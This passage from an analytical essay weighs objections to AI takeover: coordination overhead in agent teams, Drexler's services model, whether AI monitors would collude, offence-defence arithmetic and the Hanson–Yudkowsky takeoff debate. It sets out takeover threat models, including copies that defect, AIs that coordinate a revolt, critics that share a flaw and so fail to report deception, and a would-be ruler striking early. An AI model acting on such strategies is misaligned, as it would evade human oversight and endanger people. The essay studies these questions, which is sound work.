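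Researchers have begun to measure coordination overhead in teams of AI agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to five agents on coding jobs of twenty subtasks. Teams that divided the work among themselves sent more messages, spent more time idle and interfered with each other's work more often than teams with centrally assigned tasks. But the centrally assigned teams were more vulnerable to a single slow agent.

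They also compared the teams with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much faster a job can go when only part of it can be split up. If a fraction $p$ of the work can run in parallel on $m$ agents, the speedup is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/m}.$$

If 95 per cent of a job can run in parallel, even 10,000 agents work less than twenty times as fast as one agent would. If only half can, they work less than twice as fast. This limits any single job whose steps depend on one another, such as designing a weapon. It limits running a world less, because jobs like repairing a bridge in Peru and bringing in the harvest in Poland can proceed independently.

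*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that, with a fixed budget, each agent's reasoning got sharply worse once a team had more than three or four members. But a central coordinator improved results on a financial task by up to 80.8 per cent, so the benefits of coordination sometimes far outweighed the overhead. Reducing the number of links between agents can also make agreement harder. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), groups of up to 100 agents could talk only to their direct neighbours, and only groups in which every agent was linked to every other reached consensus consistently.

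Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative to both the hub and the full network in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*. Their agents posted results to a shared store and searched it, much as people use the Web. Each search returns at most a fixed number of messages, so the reading per search doesn't grow with the group, and messages rank higher when later work builds on them. One agent found 10.6 per cent of the contradictions planted in software manuals, and eight agents found 57.5 per cent. The method continued to scale up to 128 agents, and when an agent dropped out, the group lost roughly that agent's labour. The link counts therefore apply to particular designs and aren't a general limit. But a ruler would sometimes need 10,000 agents to agree on one decision, which is harder than finding another agent's useful result.

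### Delay, divergence and mutiny

The objection is strongest when it relies on physical limits, such as signal delay, rather than on human failings. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world through optical fibre, and as long again to come back. To an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, that round trip would be like a wait of more than three minutes, and a reply from Mars would seem to take between several days and a month. As the parts of such an AI think faster, each must therefore decide more before it hears from the others.

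Copies may also diverge. Two identical copies will have different experiences if one runs a port and the other runs a hospital, and if they learn from those experiences, their aims may change along with their knowledge. Some goals conflict from the moment of copying. If the original AI wanted itself to survive, each copy will want its own survival, and they will be at odds if only one computer is left to run on. The AI could reset its copies every night, but it would then lose what they had learned or have to spend resources merging it.

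Divergence could lead to open conflict. Some people who take the risk of AI takeover seriously expect this, because they think the most powerful AIs will be teams. A hundred people may be only ten times as powerful as one, but that is still a large gain, and a team of superintelligent AIs should likewise be more powerful than any one of its members. An AI could use the same computing power to make itself smarter, but a single mind makes fewer decisions per second than a team does. The team would then have the usual problems, including management overhead, members with their own aims, and defection. The result might look more like a government or a corporation than a single agent, but humans could still lose control of the world to it.

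### Dai's reply and Shah's reservation

The best-known reply is that most coordination costs come from people wanting different things, whereas copies of an AI could all want the same thing. Wei Dai (2019) makes this argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Dai accepts that coordination costs among humans grow faster than the number of people involved, and that this is why companies stop growing. But if every worker in a company were an AGI trying to do what the chief executive wants, no one would need monitoring, hide information to get a better deal, or spend effort on looking busy, so the company could grow much larger.

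Monopolies show how differing aims waste resources. A monopolist who knew the most each buyer would pay could charge each one slightly less, and every worthwhile sale would go ahead. Buyers won't reveal this, so the monopolist sets one price and loses some of the sales. If two monopolies in different industries merge, they can supply each other at cost, which removes the loss between them. On grounds of efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. Some countries might then nationalize all their productive resources, put one AGI in charge and outcompete the rest.

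Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes how such a company might work from the inside. Copies of an AI chief executive replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, and a central AI keeps reabsorbing what they learn. The AIs exchange their internal representations directly, so they almost never misunderstand one another. In Williamson's terms, $a$ would be close to 1. Patel gives only a 25 per cent chance that this is roughly right, and doubts that one firm would necessarily absorb the whole economy. Like Davidson, Patel thinks a firm that grew too large might lose the guidance of outside markets.

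Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found Dai's argument compelling for AGIs that share an aim, but had a reservation, which the two discussed in the comments under Dai's post. AGIs that share an aim can still have different information and skills. In Shah's experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan, so far as there was one, was too large and complex to understand easily, rather than a conflict of aims with the company. Shah suggested that working without a full understanding of the plan might be most efficient even for perfectly loyal staff, since explaining all of it to everyone could take more effort than it saved.

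Dai proposed calling these "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences" and argued that they needn't limit size. A company of loyal workers could adopt what the economist Robin Hanson calls the "divisions" model. Each division runs like a separate company, and the chief executive steps in only on the rare occasions when joint action would help. The merged firm then does at least as well as its parts would separately.

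Shah objected that divisions under one owner no longer compete, so the firm loses the information that comes from seeing which companies fail. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts and the firm could close the ones that lost money. Shah pointed out that this works less well if each division has become the only supplier of what it makes, because the firm then has nothing to replace it with. Shah nonetheless came to think that conflicts of aim are a significantly bigger problem than the others. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that coordination can be quite poor even when values match perfectly. Dai asked Hanson what the other factors were and got no answer.

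Dai's reply seems right about the costs that come from differing aims, and Canbäck's list suggests that these make up much of what limits human firms. The divisions model also avoids plans that are too large to understand, but it does this by giving up most central direction. It therefore answers the claim that one agent couldn't own everything better than the claim that one agent couldn't direct everything. The reply also assumes that copies keep the same aims while they specialize. Dai thinks they probably would, but nobody has tested this over years of separate learning by AIs with real power.

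### The Navier–Stokes agents

In September 2026 a team of AI agents solved a famous problem in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about ninety years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and found it 88 hours after the first agents started. Converting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it took another 17 hours. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

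A group of 10,000 agents can work on a problem without being overwhelmed by its own messages. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, whereas the total would have been nearly 100 million if each agent had messaged every other agent once. They also produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. Most of their effort apparently went into working rather than communicating, though one message may have had many readers.

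OpenAI staff did some of the coordinating, so the case doesn't show 10,000 agents organizing themselves from start to finish. The staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups and moved agents from other problems to this one. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. The staff also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

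Mathematical work is also unusually easy to coordinate. Thousands of agents can try different approaches without interfering with one another, a failed attempt harms nobody, and one success is enough. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so the agents don't have to trust one another or reach a compromise. There is no such test for running a country. Two agencies can't both build incompatible flood defences on the same river and see later which was right, and people may disagree for decades about whether a tax worked. The effort also lasted less than four days, which gave the copies little time to diverge.

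### When overhead threatens a ruler

Coase's account explains where a firm stops growing. The firm doesn't usually collapse at that point, but buys from others whatever it can't organize cheaply itself. An AI with the same problem could leave the rest of the economy to markets, or neglect it. Overhead that grows with the amount administered therefore limits how much the AI can run, but the AI can avoid much of that overhead by running less. The overhead threatens the AI's dominance only if it affects the activities that keep the AI supreme, such as research, fighting and watching for rivals.

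The need to coordinate might let a rival catch up by making the ruler slow. Suppose the ruler holds nine tenths of the world's resources and wastes half of them, while a rival holds the other tenth and wastes nothing. The ruler can still put 4.5 times as much to use. If the rival's resources double every year and the ruler's every two years, the rival catches up in a little over four years. For this to happen, a rival must already exist, it must be able to keep growing faster, and the ruler must fail to stop it before then. The ruler must also be unable to assign suppression to a small, fast unit that its bureaucracy doesn't slow down. Canbäck's finding that diseconomies of scale hurt growth more than profits gives this version of the objection some support. But the firms in that study could not lawfully use force against a competitor, as a ruler could against a rival.

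If Dai's argument is correct, it reverses this version of the objection, because the centralized side would be faster. Shah doubted that efficiency would decide the outcome between countries, and asked what would make an inefficient country disappear if nobody attacked it. Dai answered that it would fall behind in resources and bargaining power, and that military competition would add to the pressure. Shah agreed about military competition. But Shah's question also raises a problem for critics who expect overhead to bring down a ruler, since an inefficient ruler with no armed competitors might last a very long time.

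The other danger is that some of the ruler's own copies turn against it. Suppose each of 10,000 copies has an independent one in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is then about 63 per cent. But a lone defector with a ten-thousandth of the ruler's resources would not be much of a rival. Division threatens domination only if the copies' aims diverge enough that some want independence or power, rather than just a different budget for ports. The defectors must also control enough computers, weapons or factories to survive, and the other copies must fail to notice or correct them in time.

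Bostrom expects an AI to do better than human organizations here. In a passage from his book *Superintelligence* that a reader quoted under Dai's post, he points out that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe. That would make both growth and secrecy easier. But if the loyalty has a flaw, identical copies probably share it, so the assumption that copies defect independently may be wrong. There might be no defectors for years and then thousands at once. That could end the ruler's supremacy, though the copies that won the fight might take its place.

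## The objection that AI will be many services that check one another

The objections from knowledge and from coordination are about how much a single AI could manage. Another objection is that advanced AI will instead arrive as a great many systems, each built for a particular job, and any dangerous agent will have to deal with others that are just as able. The fullest version is Eric Drexler's 200-page report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked.

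### How the services model works

Drexler starts from the way people do AI research, rather than from the usual takeover story in which one AI improves itself. The research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, searching for better network designs, writing benchmarks and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything. If AI can speed up every human task, it can speed up these too, and better tools then make the next improvement quicker to find. Progress could become very fast and reach a superhuman level through improvements to the technology as a whole, without any program having to rewrite itself.

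Drexler calls each task-performing system a service, and he counts developing new services as a service too. Suppose a hospital wants software that can read a new kind of scan. Development services would interpret the request, suggest designs, build and test them, and monitor the result in use. The finished scan reader would contain none of those development services. The whole collection of services has general intelligence because it can supply a system for any task, including tasks nobody has thought of yet.

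Drexler often uses translation as an example. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job is to turn a text in one language into a text in another. That job doesn't include acquiring more computers or preventing its own shutdown. Agents still exist in Drexler's model, as one kind of product among others. He sees little practical reason to build a general agent that modifies itself, since the services could already do anything useful it could. But he thinks people probably will build one unless somebody actively prevents it, so his model doesn't rule out dangerous agents.

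### What a collection of services rules out

People who worried about AI takeover had often assumed that a group of very capable AIs would act like one agent with one goal. This assumption comes from decision theory, where a rational agent's choices fit some utility function. The function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. Drexler replies that fitting a utility function is a weak requirement that even a program that never does anything would meet. He adds that a group of rational agents need not have a utility function of its own.

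Services that settle disagreements by majority vote may have no utility function as a group. For example, three services might rank plans $A$, $B$ and $C$ in the orders $A, B, C$; $B, C, A$; and $C, A, B$. Two of the three then prefer $A$ to $B$, two prefer $B$ to $C$, and two prefer $C$ to $A$. A utility function for the group would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which is impossible. Drexler also points out that a client can take one service's answer to a competitor and ask what is wrong with it, which nobody can do with a single agent.

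A collection of capable AIs need not be one agent, but it could contain one or become one. Drexler concedes that people could assemble services into a unified agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an agent that could administer the world, or one that could dominate it.

The model also implies that economic work will be spread over many systems. Even a goal as broad as curing cancer would be divided among systems that develop techniques, run experiments, allocate money and criticize proposals, with doctors, patients and regulators involved as well. This suggests that no single AI will do all the work of administering the world. Dividing the work makes central direction less necessary, but one party can still direct work that many others do, as a minister directs a ministry full of specialists. Drexler himself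 writes that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralization. He adds that if progress depended on proprietary tools, fast progress could open wide gaps between competitors and concentrate the strongest capabilities in a leader. One company could own all the services, and a comprehensive set would include a service for coordinating the rest.

### How large the services will be

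Robin Hanson welcomed the report in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). He had long argued that innovation is rarely lumpy, meaning that progress seldom comes in leaps big enough to put one project far ahead. Drexler's argument is about lumpy tasks. A task is lumpy if dividing it among separate systems would be very inefficient, like having one driver steer a car while another brakes. If most tasks divide easily, each service can have a job so narrow that the service has little reason to take over the world.

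The critics whom Hanson quotes suspect that some AI services will be large. Rohin Shah expected services to come first, but thought that a single general system would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. Another critic argued that if many services need similar faculties, merging them would be more efficient. Hanson compares these worries to Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalist industries would merge into a few giant firms. Economists have studied Coase's question of what limits the size of firms, and Hanson reports that most of them don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. The comparison is helpful, but if Dai is right, much of what limits firms is conflict among people, and AI systems might not have the same conflicts.

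Even a system that did only a tiny share of the world's work could be very dangerous if that share consisted of breaking into computers and designing weapons.

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Drexler's report in *Book Review* (2019). Alexander writes that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun separately, and that AI might likewise be built as separate services. But Alexander had doubts, since some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, offer few past cases to learn from and seem to need general common sense. Training in simulated worlds might produce agents with drives more readily than it produces services. Intelligence may also depend on choosing what to look at and whom to ask, and it is unclear how far a system can do that without being an agent. Alexander expected pressure to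 build agents eventually, because they would be more effective, but came to no firm conclusion.

Peter McCluskey, another reviewer, tested Drexler's approach on cancer research. People would divide the goal into parts and check each one, which McCluskey guessed might delay a cure by anything from hours to months. McCluskey thought most people would probably accept the delay, but found the case unsettlingly close to one in which they would give the whole job to an agent. McCluskey also saw a weakness in the assumption that fairly responsible organizations will have these services well before anyone else can build something as powerful. McCluskey was about 50 per cent confident that services, with normal vigilance, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI.

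Drexler revisited the report in 2023, after large language models had become widespread. He thought his account of how AI work is organized had held up well, but he had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, and was surprised that a single general model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his claim that general agents would be more complicated to build, and that such agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. He also warned that a model able to imitate all sorts of people could readily act out the worst kinds of agent.

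The agent teams of 2026 match part of Drexler's 2019 picture. The group effort behind the Navier–Stokes proof looks much more like his automated research than a lone machine rewriting itself. His later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, says that systems with many components have become dominant and that agentic workflows organize work on particular tasks. But the components are often general-purpose agents. A model that can work on a proof can also write software, plan an election campaign or look for holes in a bank's security. A company that believes it has ten services checking one another may therefore have ten copies of one model.

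### Preparing before a dangerous agent appears

Drexler's argument against domination depends more on the order of events than on how narrow the services are. Bostrom had written that a superintelligent AI might have "superpowers" in fields such as hacking, strategy and weapons research, meaning abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. Drexler distinguishes these from supercapabilities, which need only be enormous by present standards. An AI that could defeat the world of 2019 might have no special advantage in a world whose defenders had equally good tools. Drexler thinks such tools will exist, or easily could, before any superintelligent agent does.

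Drexler proposes that people use superhuman AIs to prepare defences before anyone needs them. The AIs would first compete in teams in simulations, with attackers looking for every way to do serious damage and defenders looking for ways to stop them by a wide margin. The simulations would favour the attackers in their physical assumptions but give the defenders far more resources, as Drexler expects them to have in reality. The world would then put the successful defences in place. After that, security services would monitor what untrusted actors could physically do and step in to forestall threats. They would need a reliable upper limit on each actor's dangerous capabilities, but wouldn't need to know or change its goals. If all this worked, people could live alongside superintelligent agents that did not share their values.

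The conditions are demanding. Superhuman services must come before the dangerous agent, and the world must spend heavily on defence while nobody can yet interfere. The contests must also be thorough. Drexler says this calls for a good approximation to "technological completion", at least on paper, meaning designs for nearly every possible technology. If the contests overlook even one weapon, the agent might use it. The defences must also be truly defensive. Present-day deterrence relies on offensive weapons, so one country's precautions alarm its neighbours and can start an arms race.

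Drexler sets aside what he calls "thorny, path-dependent questions" about what people would want and do. He also grants that automated research could open a large gap between the first and second contenders and give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. He concludes that unaligned agents need not threaten the world's stability, which is a weaker claim than that they won't. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his later work, lists some questions he leaves underexplored, including how far economic power will concentrate and how such a world could fail.

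Under this proposal, an organization that watches every untrusted actor and can stop any of them comes close to having the power Bostrom attributes to a singleton, which is to prevent all threats to its supremacy. If one authority ran it, this defence against a singleton could become one. Drexler hopes for impartial services, perhaps under several coexisting systems of law, but he leaves open how they would come about.

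Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather spread the defences out. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) criticizes a well-known scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and leads to either utopia or annihilation by 2030. He objects that the leading AI's abilities grow rapidly in this scenario while everyone else's stay roughly the same. He prefers technologies that "armor the sheep", such as early detection of new pathogens and more secure software, to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". He warns that a powerful AI could subvert a centralized defence and use it to attack.

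Either kind of defence has to be ready in time. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter asks why nobody would have built these defences before the crisis. The commenter points out that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest massively in protection. In his later essay, Drexler is more hopeful about a late start. He argues that AI could design and produce defensive systems so quickly that governments could change course under pressure, provided analysts had worked out the options beforehand. This makes timing less critical, but an attacker could work just as quickly and might have started sooner.

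### Whether many AIs would balance one another

A prepared defence run by AIs also depends on those AIs staying loyal. Drexler argues that collusion among AIs is fragile. Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed even if some refuse to take part. Developers can create the opposite conditions by using many AIs with different training and information, and no memory from one job to the next. If developers also reward the AIs for exposing one another's mistakes, one honest critic can foil a plot.

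Suppose each of ten critics has a 50% chance of not reporting a deceptive answer. If they decide independently, none will report it in about one case in a thousand. But if they are ten copies of one model with the same flaw, the chance that none reports it could be close to 50%.

Drexler makes this argument about systems that answer questions. Agents that work for days, keep notes and exchange messages lose several of these protections. The Navier–Stokes agents, for example, could not have collaborated under a rule against communication. Training may weaken the protections further. *The Pando Problem* suggests that a model trained to solve large tasks by calling on copies of itself may develop habits suited to being part of a larger agent. If the copies kept those habits when they later worked for different employers, they would check one another poorly, but nobody knows whether they would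 keep them. *The Artificial Self* describes the identities of present AIs as incoherent and malleable, and predicts that they will become more stable as developers train AIs more on the output of other AIs.

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that even AIs no smarter than people could overwhelm humanity if there were enough of them. He considers the objection that no single actor will be able to bring down civilization if many companies and governments have AI. He finds this a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about new weapons. But if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against them, the conflict is between AIs and people, and what matters is each side's numbers and resources. Rivalry between ten companies would not protect them if all their AIs revolted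 together.

Karnofsky's reply is right if the AIs do cooperate, but *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"* objects that he takes this as a premise, and that it would require very fluid coordination across an enormous population. AIs whose goals differ from ours may also have goals that differ from one another's. Some might do better by reporting a plot than by joining it, and the winners of a joint revolt could come into conflict afterwards. Karnofsky's reply therefore shows that a balance among AIs might fail to protect people, but not that a single agent would end up in control.

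The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that AIs will suddenly unite. He argues that AIs will vary in how well they coordinate, and that when people hand over control of the world to AIs, the AIs will probably be only modestly better at coordinating than humans are. If separate AIs began merging into larger agents, power would concentrate gradually, and people would notice the harm before it became extreme and could pull back. Agents with different values and unequal strength also tend to settle on laws, trade and compromise, because war is wasteful and the side that starts it may lose. Barnett has put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at about 10 per cent.

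Barnett uses "merging" to mean that two agents become one agent with a mixture of their goals. If their utility functions are $U_1$ and $U_2$, the merged agent might maximize $wU_1 + (1-w)U_2$, where the weight $w$ reflects how strong each was. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. It also raises the concern that safer AIs might be left out of the strongest coalitions, because an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't. Barnett replies that current AIs cannot merge in this sense. Engineers do combine models by mixing their parameters, but Barnett doubts that the result reliably pursues a compromise between two sets of goals.

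Even if Barnett is right that coordination will improve gradually, people might not see the danger growing. A developer can run millions of copies of an AI with the same training, which provides one kind of coordination all at once. AIs could also get better at cooperating over many years but use that ability against people only at the end. Karnofsky compares an AI revolt to a civil war, in which rebels mostly avoid hopeless attacks and then move quickly when they see a chance to win together. Barnett's argument is more convincing against a sudden early merger than against a slow one that people notice but find too profitable to stop.

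### The offence-defence balance

Whether a defence holds also depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how costly it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. A crude model shows how this interacts with the other conditions. Let $A$ be the capability of the attacker and $D$ the capability that defenders have actually put to use. If stopping one unit of attack takes $k$ units of defence, the defence holds when

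$$D > kA.$$

Suppose that a rogue agent controls 1 per cent of the world's AI capability and defenders control the other 99 per cent. The defenders win if $k$ is 1 or 10, but lose if $k$ is 100. Preparation matters because $D$ counts only defences that are already deployed. If $k$ is 10 and the defenders have deployed only a tenth of their capability, they lose, because they have 9.9 units and need more than 10.

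If a fraction $f$ of the defenders' systems joins the attacker, the condition becomes

$$(1-f)D > k(A + fD).$$

If $k$ is 1, the defence fails only when almost half of the defending systems change sides, but if $k$ is 10, a little over 8 per cent is enough. A defence that is more than strong enough to stop a lone agent can therefore fail against one that recruits a modest number of the defenders' own AIs, which is why it matters so much whether those AIs share a flaw.

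The attacker's share may not stay at 1 per cent either. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Buterin explains that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power among them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. For example, if capability $x$ grows according to $dx/dt = x^2$ and one AI starts 10 per cent ahead of another, the leader will have grown a hundredfold by the time the follower has grown tenfold. Buterin thinks the worst case is a sudden leap that the first discoverer can use at once. In his case against local takeoff, Hanson argues that such leaps are unlikely.

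A single value of $k$ is also too simple, because attack is easier in some fields than in others. Buterin doesn't think one field that favours attackers is enough to defeat the defenders, since other fields can compensate. He points out that cannons made castles useless, but it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. Strong defence in other fields helps when an attacker has to win in several of them, but it helps less when one success is enough. Excellent computer security doesn't stop an engineered virus, and a capable attacker would choose the field in which defence was weakest.

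If $k$ is high, a small surviving rival can also do a would-be ruler a lot of damage with few resources, just as the ruler did to the defenders, so supremacy would be harder to keep than to win. An agent that understood this would have a strong reason to strike early and leave nobody able to strike back.

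## The objection that no single project can outgrow the rest

To strike early and win, an agent would first have to pull far ahead of everyone who might strike back. Robin Hanson has argued since 1999 that no single project is likely to do so. He argues against local takeoff, in which one project's capability rises rapidly and the rest of the world's does not. In the version he disputes, a team with a tiny fraction of the world's resources builds a machine that an ordinary person can usually beat, and a few weeks later the machine takes over the world. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks something like this is likely, calls it "foom". The two debated it on a shared blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011, and have returned to it since.

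### Many modules, many inventors

Hanson restated his argument in 2014, after reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He takes "intelligence" to mean being good at many mental tasks on average. Brains and computers both do these tasks by combining modules, parts that each do a particular job. A system that does well at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. Improving software is also a wide-ranging task, so to be far better at it than everyone else, a project would need thousands of far better modules. Hanson thinks this would take much more invention than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons could manage.

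The rest of the world is also trying to improve software, and teams sell many of their improvements to one another. Better software makes it easier to write better software, but this helps outsiders too. A project could keep its improvements secret, but then it would lose the revenue from selling them. A small project can't overtake everyone else unless it innovates faster than all of them put together, so Hanson asked what would let it do that. He found no answer in Bostrom's book.

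Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a later version of the argument. In this version, the AI might get ahead by theft as well as by invention, while the rest of the world, including other AIs, guards against theft. Hanson gives fifteen reasons for doubt. Some concern AI research. He says that in sixty years, the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to how well they worked, and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. Other reasons concern progress in general. He says most of it does not come from basic research or from a few geniuses. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than his flat assertions suggest, and Muehlhauser agreed.

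This argument is about domination, because in it the project has to outcompete the world economy, not manage it. An AI that only wanted to stop rivals would face the same competition, unless it could hold them back without outgrowing them. Lee's claim that knowledge of one field can't substitute for knowledge of another works similarly.

Hanson's case against local takeoff allows for very fast progress as long as many projects share it, and he accepted that smarter machines might greatly speed up the world economy. To refute him, one project would have to leave the others behind. His 2014 view that software might rival human abilities "in centuries" now looks too slow, since twelve years later AI was solving problems that had defeated generations of mathematicians, but that forecast was about the speed of the whole field.

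### The blacksmith in the square

Hanson compares a local takeoff to a blacksmith forging an industry. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have imagined the smith waving it as a terrible new weapon in a city square while everyone bowed. Hanson finds this silly because industry is spread over thousands of places, takes thousands of people to run and needed thousands of inventions.

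The smith can't get ahead because he would have to make most of the thousands of inventions himself while every other smith was also at work. If AI is like industry in this way, no single project will make enough of the discoveries to outgrow the others.

The thousands of people are a problem of administration. A smith who owned every mill and mine in Europe would still need millers and miners, and would have to direct them, even if he had no competitors. That difficulty wouldn't by itself create a competitor. It also applies less to AI, because a project that needs more workers can run more copies of its AI. The thousands of places matter to a conqueror who wants to keep the factories running, but less to one who only wants to keep others from having them.

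The Industrial Revolution partly supports the analogy. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold, according to Tom Davidson's Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). So a whole country could get far ahead by industrializing first, although no individual blacksmith did. Even with that lead, Britain couldn't stop Germany and the United States from catching up.

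### How long it takes to outgrow the world

Hanson doesn't put his argument into a formula. The following illustration is not his, and the project in it is imaginary. Suppose that a project starts with a share $s$ of the world's capability, that its capability grows at a steady rate $g_p$, and that everyone else's grows at $g_r$. The project reaches parity, meaning that it equals the rest of the world combined, after a time

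$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)}{g_p - g_r}.$$

Let $s$ be 0.1 per cent and let the project double its capability every month. If the rest of the world doubles every 15 years, which is Hanson's figure for the world economy, the project reaches parity in about 10 months. If the rest doubles every two months, parity takes about 20 months. If the rest also doubles every month, the project's share stays at 0.1 per cent.

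Starting small is a weak obstacle. A project a thousand times smaller would still need only about 20 months to outgrow a world that doubles every 15 years. The difference in growth rates matters much more. If the rest of the world doubles every 1.2 months, the original project needs about five years. Hanson's objection therefore depends mainly on whether the project's improvements spread to everyone else.

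However, a project could dominate the rest of the world without matching its combined capability. An AI with only hacking, one of the "superpowers" listed in *Superintelligence 8*, could be better at breaking into computers than the rest of civilization while producing a hundredth of the world's output. The rest of the world may also fail to act together. If a project had a tenth of the world's capability and the remainder were split equally among twenty groups that refused to help one another, the project would be stronger than any one of them. It could also increase its share of the world's capability by sabotaging a competing laboratory, without becoming any more capable itself.

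Parity is not sufficient either, because everyone else would still have half of the world's capability, which may be enough to fight with. Parity in one resource may also come long before parity in another. Forethought's essay describes a company with a near-monopoly on advanced AI that has \$1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about \$400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would pass \$500 trillion in nine months. The essay originally said this probably wouldn't happen, because it estimated that doubling would take about a year just after human-level AI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to catch up. A later note in the essay says faster doubling is more plausible, because the AI might first have greatly improved its own software.

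### Tools that improve tools

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who deliberately used his team's tools to build better ones. The team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

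Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools hadn't improved his team's thinking enough for the gains to keep compounding, but that an AI that improved its own thinking would be in a different position. His favourite precedent is the human brain, which differs only modestly from a chimpanzee's and yet let humans outcompete every other animal. Hanson explains this by saying the difference allowed humans to share culture, so that innovations accumulated. If so, the winner was a whole species whose members learned from one another, which fits Hanson's view better than a lone genius would. Still, humans outcompeted chimpanzees without any single human outgrowing the rest.

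### Nanotechnology and self-sufficiency

Much of the debate was about how self-sufficient a project could be. Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, had already listed local takeoff among several dreams of self-sufficiency, along with independent space colonies and the desktop factories that Drexler expected from nanotechnology. Hanson suspects that people imagine the future this way because their ancestors lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and the trading groups stay far ahead.

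Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* (2008) describes how self-sufficiency might let one project outgrow the rest. A software company has to buy its chips and electricity, and writing better software doesn't make them cheaper. But a factory that could build solar cells and copies of itself out of atoms would have "swallowed" its supply chain, and an improvement anywhere in the process could speed up the rest. Yudkowsky guesses that a modern computer sent back to 1950 wouldn't have enabled even the Soviet Union to take over the world, because nobody could have made more computers like it. A self-copying factory with a library of designs might have made a takeover possible.

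By one calculation, some self-copying machines could spread over the Earth in two days. But he concedes that if one of a hundred competing groups built such machines a week before the others, it would still need weapons or some means of surveillance, which take time to design. He also concedes that self-copying comes in degrees. By the time one country has machines that make all their own parts, others may have machines that make 99 per cent of theirs, and countries with nuclear missiles would still have them.

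His readers discussed the reverse case, in which a country has the weapon but not the size. One asked whether Panama could have conquered the world in 1945 if it had been the only country with the atom bomb. Another answered that nobody would have dared to attack Panama, but that it probably had too few people and too few ways to deliver the bombs.

A short lead would matter more if research ran at machine speed. Yudkowsky imagines emulated human researchers running 10,000 times faster than people, so that an hour gives them about a year to work. If they use that year to become ten times faster still, the next hour gives them about ten years. A one-day lead might then be enough to outgrow the rest. Yudkowsky didn't believe this scenario and expected an unfriendly AI to end the world first. He claimed more generally that races become less stable as competitors depend less on outsiders and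 turn discoveries into further discoveries more quickly.

Hanson and Yudkowsky are partly answering different questions. Hanson predicts that projects will keep depending on the rest of the world, and Yudkowsky describes what could happen if one stopped. A reader who commented on both posts pointed out a third possibility, that a company like Google can use everything the outside world offers without sharing everything it builds. It gives up some income by keeping its best technology private, but it doesn't have to stop trading. This is a good reply to Hanson, because a project that buys its chips from others and keeps its methods secret is not isolated.

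### What a winner would do

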